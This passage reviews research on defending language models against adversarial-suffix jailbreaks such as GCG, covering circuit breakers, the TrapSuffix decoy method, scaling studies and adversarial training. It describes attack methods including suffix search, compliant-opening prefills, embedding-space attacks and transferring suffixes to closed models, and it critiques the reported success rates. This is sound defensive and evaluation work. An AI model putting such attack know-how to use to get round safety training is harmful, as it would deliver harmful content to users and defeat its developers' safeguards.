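Refusal training and R2D2 both act mainly on the choice between refusing and complying. If a suffix gets the model past that choice, the rest of a harmful answer may still be easy to produce. Zou, Phan and colleagues try to stop the model from producing the answer at all with a method called circuit breaking, which works on the vectors inside the network.

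Training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers and the other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. For each text, the program compares the vectors in the model being trained with those in a frozen copy of the original. For harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the two, with negative values counted as zero:

rerouting loss = max(0, (new · old) / (length of new × length of old))

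For ordinary text, it is the distance between them:

retain loss = length of (new − old)

Suppose a harmful passage gives the vector (3, 4) in the original model. If the new vector is (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96, and training pushes the new vector further from the original. At (4, −3), the similarity and the loss are both zero. Harmful text should then no longer lead to the internal state the model needs to continue it, and the reply breaks down or turns into a refusal. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and gradually shifts weight to the other loss until the two count equally.

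If a model already refuses well, a harmful request may never produce the internal states that the training is meant to change. The researchers therefore removed the requests from some training examples and kept only the harmful answers.

This approach doesn't depend on recognising a suffix, which may be why it also worked against attacks not used in training. When testers started the model's reply with a compliant opening, Llama-3-8B complied with 84.9 per cent of requests before circuit breaking and 3.3 per cent after it. On Mistral, however, circuit breakers did slightly worse than R2D2 against GCG.

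The original tests also included an attacker who could adjust the input embeddings freely, without matching real tokens. That attacker succeeded 15.7 per cent of the time on Mistral and 9.6 per cent on Llama 3. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later reached a 100 per cent success rate with such attacks. Users of a chat service can't enter these inputs, and Schwinn acknowledges that the finding may not carry over to attacks made of real text. But it shows that the harmful content was still accessible, and that the original tests greatly understated how often a determined white-box attacker could succeed.

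Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened inside the model in another way, by weakening the attention links that a suffix relies on. Their method changes the calculation each time the model runs, whereas circuit breakers are part of its weights.

### Misleading the search

Du and colleagues try to divert searches towards 100 "trap" tokens that are rare in ordinary text. They do this by fine-tuning a small set of added weights, about 0.1 per cent of the model's size or less. The fine-tuning is also meant to stop the trap tokens from producing harmful answers. If a search still finds a suffix that works, a trap token in the suffix should reveal that it came from a search.

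To train the model, the program takes random suffixes and makes a second version of each with trap tokens inserted. Write *L*(random) and *L*(trap) for the loss on a harmful target after each version. The first two training terms are:

attraction = max(0, L(trap) − L(random) + 0.42)

safety = 2.0 − L(trap)

The first term pushes the trap suffix's loss to at least 0.42 below the random suffix's, which should draw a search towards the trap. The second pushes the trap suffix's loss up. If the random suffix has a loss of 2.0 and the trap suffix 1.8, the first term is 0.22 and the second is 0.20, for a total of 0.42.

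The two terms partly cancel. As long as the first is above zero, their sum is 2.42 − *L*(random), which doesn't depend on the trap suffix's loss and falls only when the random suffix's loss rises. On paper, these two terms mostly make harmful targets less likely after any suffix, which seems closer to ordinary refusal training than to a trap.

The other two terms are closer to the stated design. One adjusts the gradient so that a trap token looks like the best substitution. The other makes the model answer a trap suffix with a harmless reply that is not a refusal. Some search programs stop as soon as refusal phrases disappear, so these replies make them stop too early. Between 96 and 100 per cent of the replies that one such program counted as successes were harmless.

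The main comparison covered five attack methods on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, all released before 2025, with 100 requests in each case. It also included guard models, which are separate models that check prompts or replies.

| Defence | Average success rate | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | none |
| Perplexity filter | 36% | 0.1 seconds |
| Llama Guard, checking prompts | 26% | 0.4 seconds |
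| SmoothLLM | 23% | 38.8 seconds |
| TrapSuffix | 1% | almost none |
| WildGuard, checking prompts | under 1% | 2.3 seconds |

The average attack success rate against the perplexity filter is high largely because some of the five methods produce text that the filter doesn't flag. It cut GCG's success rate to between 3 and 9 per cent.

The abstract gives TrapSuffix's average success rate as below 0.01 per cent, but the results table lists the fraction 0.01, which is 1 per cent. The 1 per cent leaves out most of the harmful replies, because Du and colleagues count an attack as a failure if they can trace it. About 1,500 attempts produced 124 successful jailbreaks, or 8 per cent, and the researchers traced 109 of them. A rate of 8 per cent is still a large improvement on 53 per cent, but a harmful answer has already reached the user by the time anyone traces it.

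Tracing was also uneven, flagging all 91 successful attacks from one method but only four of GCG's nine. A single trap token is enough to flag a message, and on Vicuna at least a tenth of ordinary instructions seem to have contained one.

The test may also have been too easy. The harmful questions for both training and testing came from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100, so the model may have learned to handle those particular questions. Fine-tuning lowered Vicuna's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54.6 to 50.4 per cent. The other two models' scores fell by less than two points.

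### An attacker who knew about the traps

Du and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the defence. They gave GCG a list of between 20 and 100 per cent of the trap tokens to avoid and ran it on 25 requests to Qwen2.5-7B, but it never succeeded. With the full list, none of its suffixes contained a trap token, so tracing would have been useless and the defence depended entirely on the search failing. A fully informed attacker still failed when given up to 4,000 steps.

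Zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent. GCG had succeeded on only 28 per cent of requests to this model without any defence, so the researchers could expect only about seven successes in 25 without TrapSuffix. The search was also weaker than the original GCG, testing 64 candidates per step instead of 512. If the 4,000-step run kept that setting, it made about 256,000 evaluations, as many as a standard run in 2023.

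In these tests, the attacker avoided certain tokens and searched for longer, but did not redesign the search around the defence. The results therefore show that TrapSuffix does not depend on keeping its token list secret. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against other search methods or a more thoroughly adapted attack.

It is also unclear whether the traps themselves provide the protection. Removing any one or two of the four training terms left GCG's success rate at zero on 25 requests. But GCG had succeeded on only four of those requests without a defence, so the experiment could hardly have detected which terms mattered. Using all four terms did leave more traces, with trap tokens appearing in 24 per cent of suffixes, compared with at most 12 per cent when the researchers removed any term.

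### Do larger models resist better?

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* seems to support the idea that larger models are more resistant, in which case the problem might shrink without any special defence. GPT-4o judged that GCG succeeded on 62.6 per cent of harmful requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9 per cent to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0 per cent to GPT-OSS-20B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers attribute the decline to the more complex loss landscapes of larger models, but did not measure that complexity.

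These models differ in more than size. They come from three developers, and GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an ordinary compliant opening may be a poor target for attacks on it. The gap between the two smaller models also nearly disappeared on harmful coding requests, where GCG succeeded 66.1 per cent of the time on Qwen and 63.4 per cent on Llama. If size were the main cause, the gap should have been similar for both kinds of request. Differences in what each developer's refusal training covered would explain the pattern better.

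The search also used only about 20,000 evaluations (200 steps of 100 candidates), less than a tenth as many as the original GCG. The 4 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B is therefore the result of a short search, not an upper limit.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) separates these explanations better by comparing models of different sizes within the same family. The researchers turned ten Pythia models, with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, into classifiers for six tasks, such as detecting spam. The models had no safety training. The researchers then used GCG to find a separate ten-token suffix for each text.

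Larger models were harder to mislead on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG misled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, a model with about 6.7 billion parameters was easier to mislead than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed. These results agree with the comparison of 33 chat models and defences by Mazeika and colleagues, who found no relationship between size and robustness.

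The pattern changed for Qwen2.5 chat models, which had safety training. Each larger model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, resisted GCG better. Howe and colleagues counted only requests that a model had refused without a suffix, so the smaller models' weaker refusals don't explain the trend. They suspect that larger models learn more from the same safety training. This would fit the earlier finding that models with preference optimisation often resisted better than those without it, although the effects of size and training are hard to separate in both comparisons.

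A fixed number of search steps could exaggerate the advantage of larger models. Larger Pythia models needed more steps for the same success rate, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. Each step also takes more compute on a larger model. Overall, success rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, so the success rate at one amount of compute is a poor guide to how well a model would resist a longer search.

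### Who gains when both sides spend more?

Howe and colleagues also used adversarial training on the classifiers. In each round, they ran GCG on 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation.

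The protection carried over to BEAST, a weaker search method. Larger models also resisted better than small ones when the sequence appeared slightly earlier in the text, but no model resisted reliably when the sequence was moved far. Like R2D2, these models learned to resist sequences beyond the exact ones in their training, but not every kind of attack.

To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much computing an attacker needed to keep a success rate of 2 per cent as the developer spent more on adversarial training. The relationship was roughly:

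attack computing needed = c × (defence computing)ˢ

The exponent *s* was below 1 for every model size. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much computing for training would only double the computing an attacker needed to keep the same success rate. An attacker who also used four times as much would then have twice the computing needed.

Larger models had a higher *c*, so attacking them took more compute for a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if models keep growing and this trend continues. This extrapolates a long way from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and mostly from one task. A developer also trains a model only once, while an attacker in these tests had to run a new search for every text. A universal sequence would remove much of the attacker's disadvantage.

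### How current models stand

None of these experiments measured how well the leading closed models of 2026 resist nonsense sequences. The most recent closed models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini, both released in 2025 or earlier and since replaced. Du and colleagues tested them with suffixes found on three open models, using a search method designed to find suffixes that also work on other models.

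| Model used in the search | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 11% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 3% |

Suffixes therefore still transferred in 2025, but their success depended heavily on the source model. The table does not give success rates without a suffix, so some of the attacks might have succeeded without one. It also does not show what an attacker could achieve by adapting a search to either service.

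A developer's overall jailbreak rate wouldn't show whether a newer model resists nonsense sequences, because it can combine them with readable prompts. R2D2's results show that success rates for the two can differ widely. A useful evaluation would measure nonsense sequences separately and report the success rate without them, the attacker's access and computing budget, and which filters were on. It would also have to use a search adapted to the complete system, since a filter can hide weaknesses in the model.
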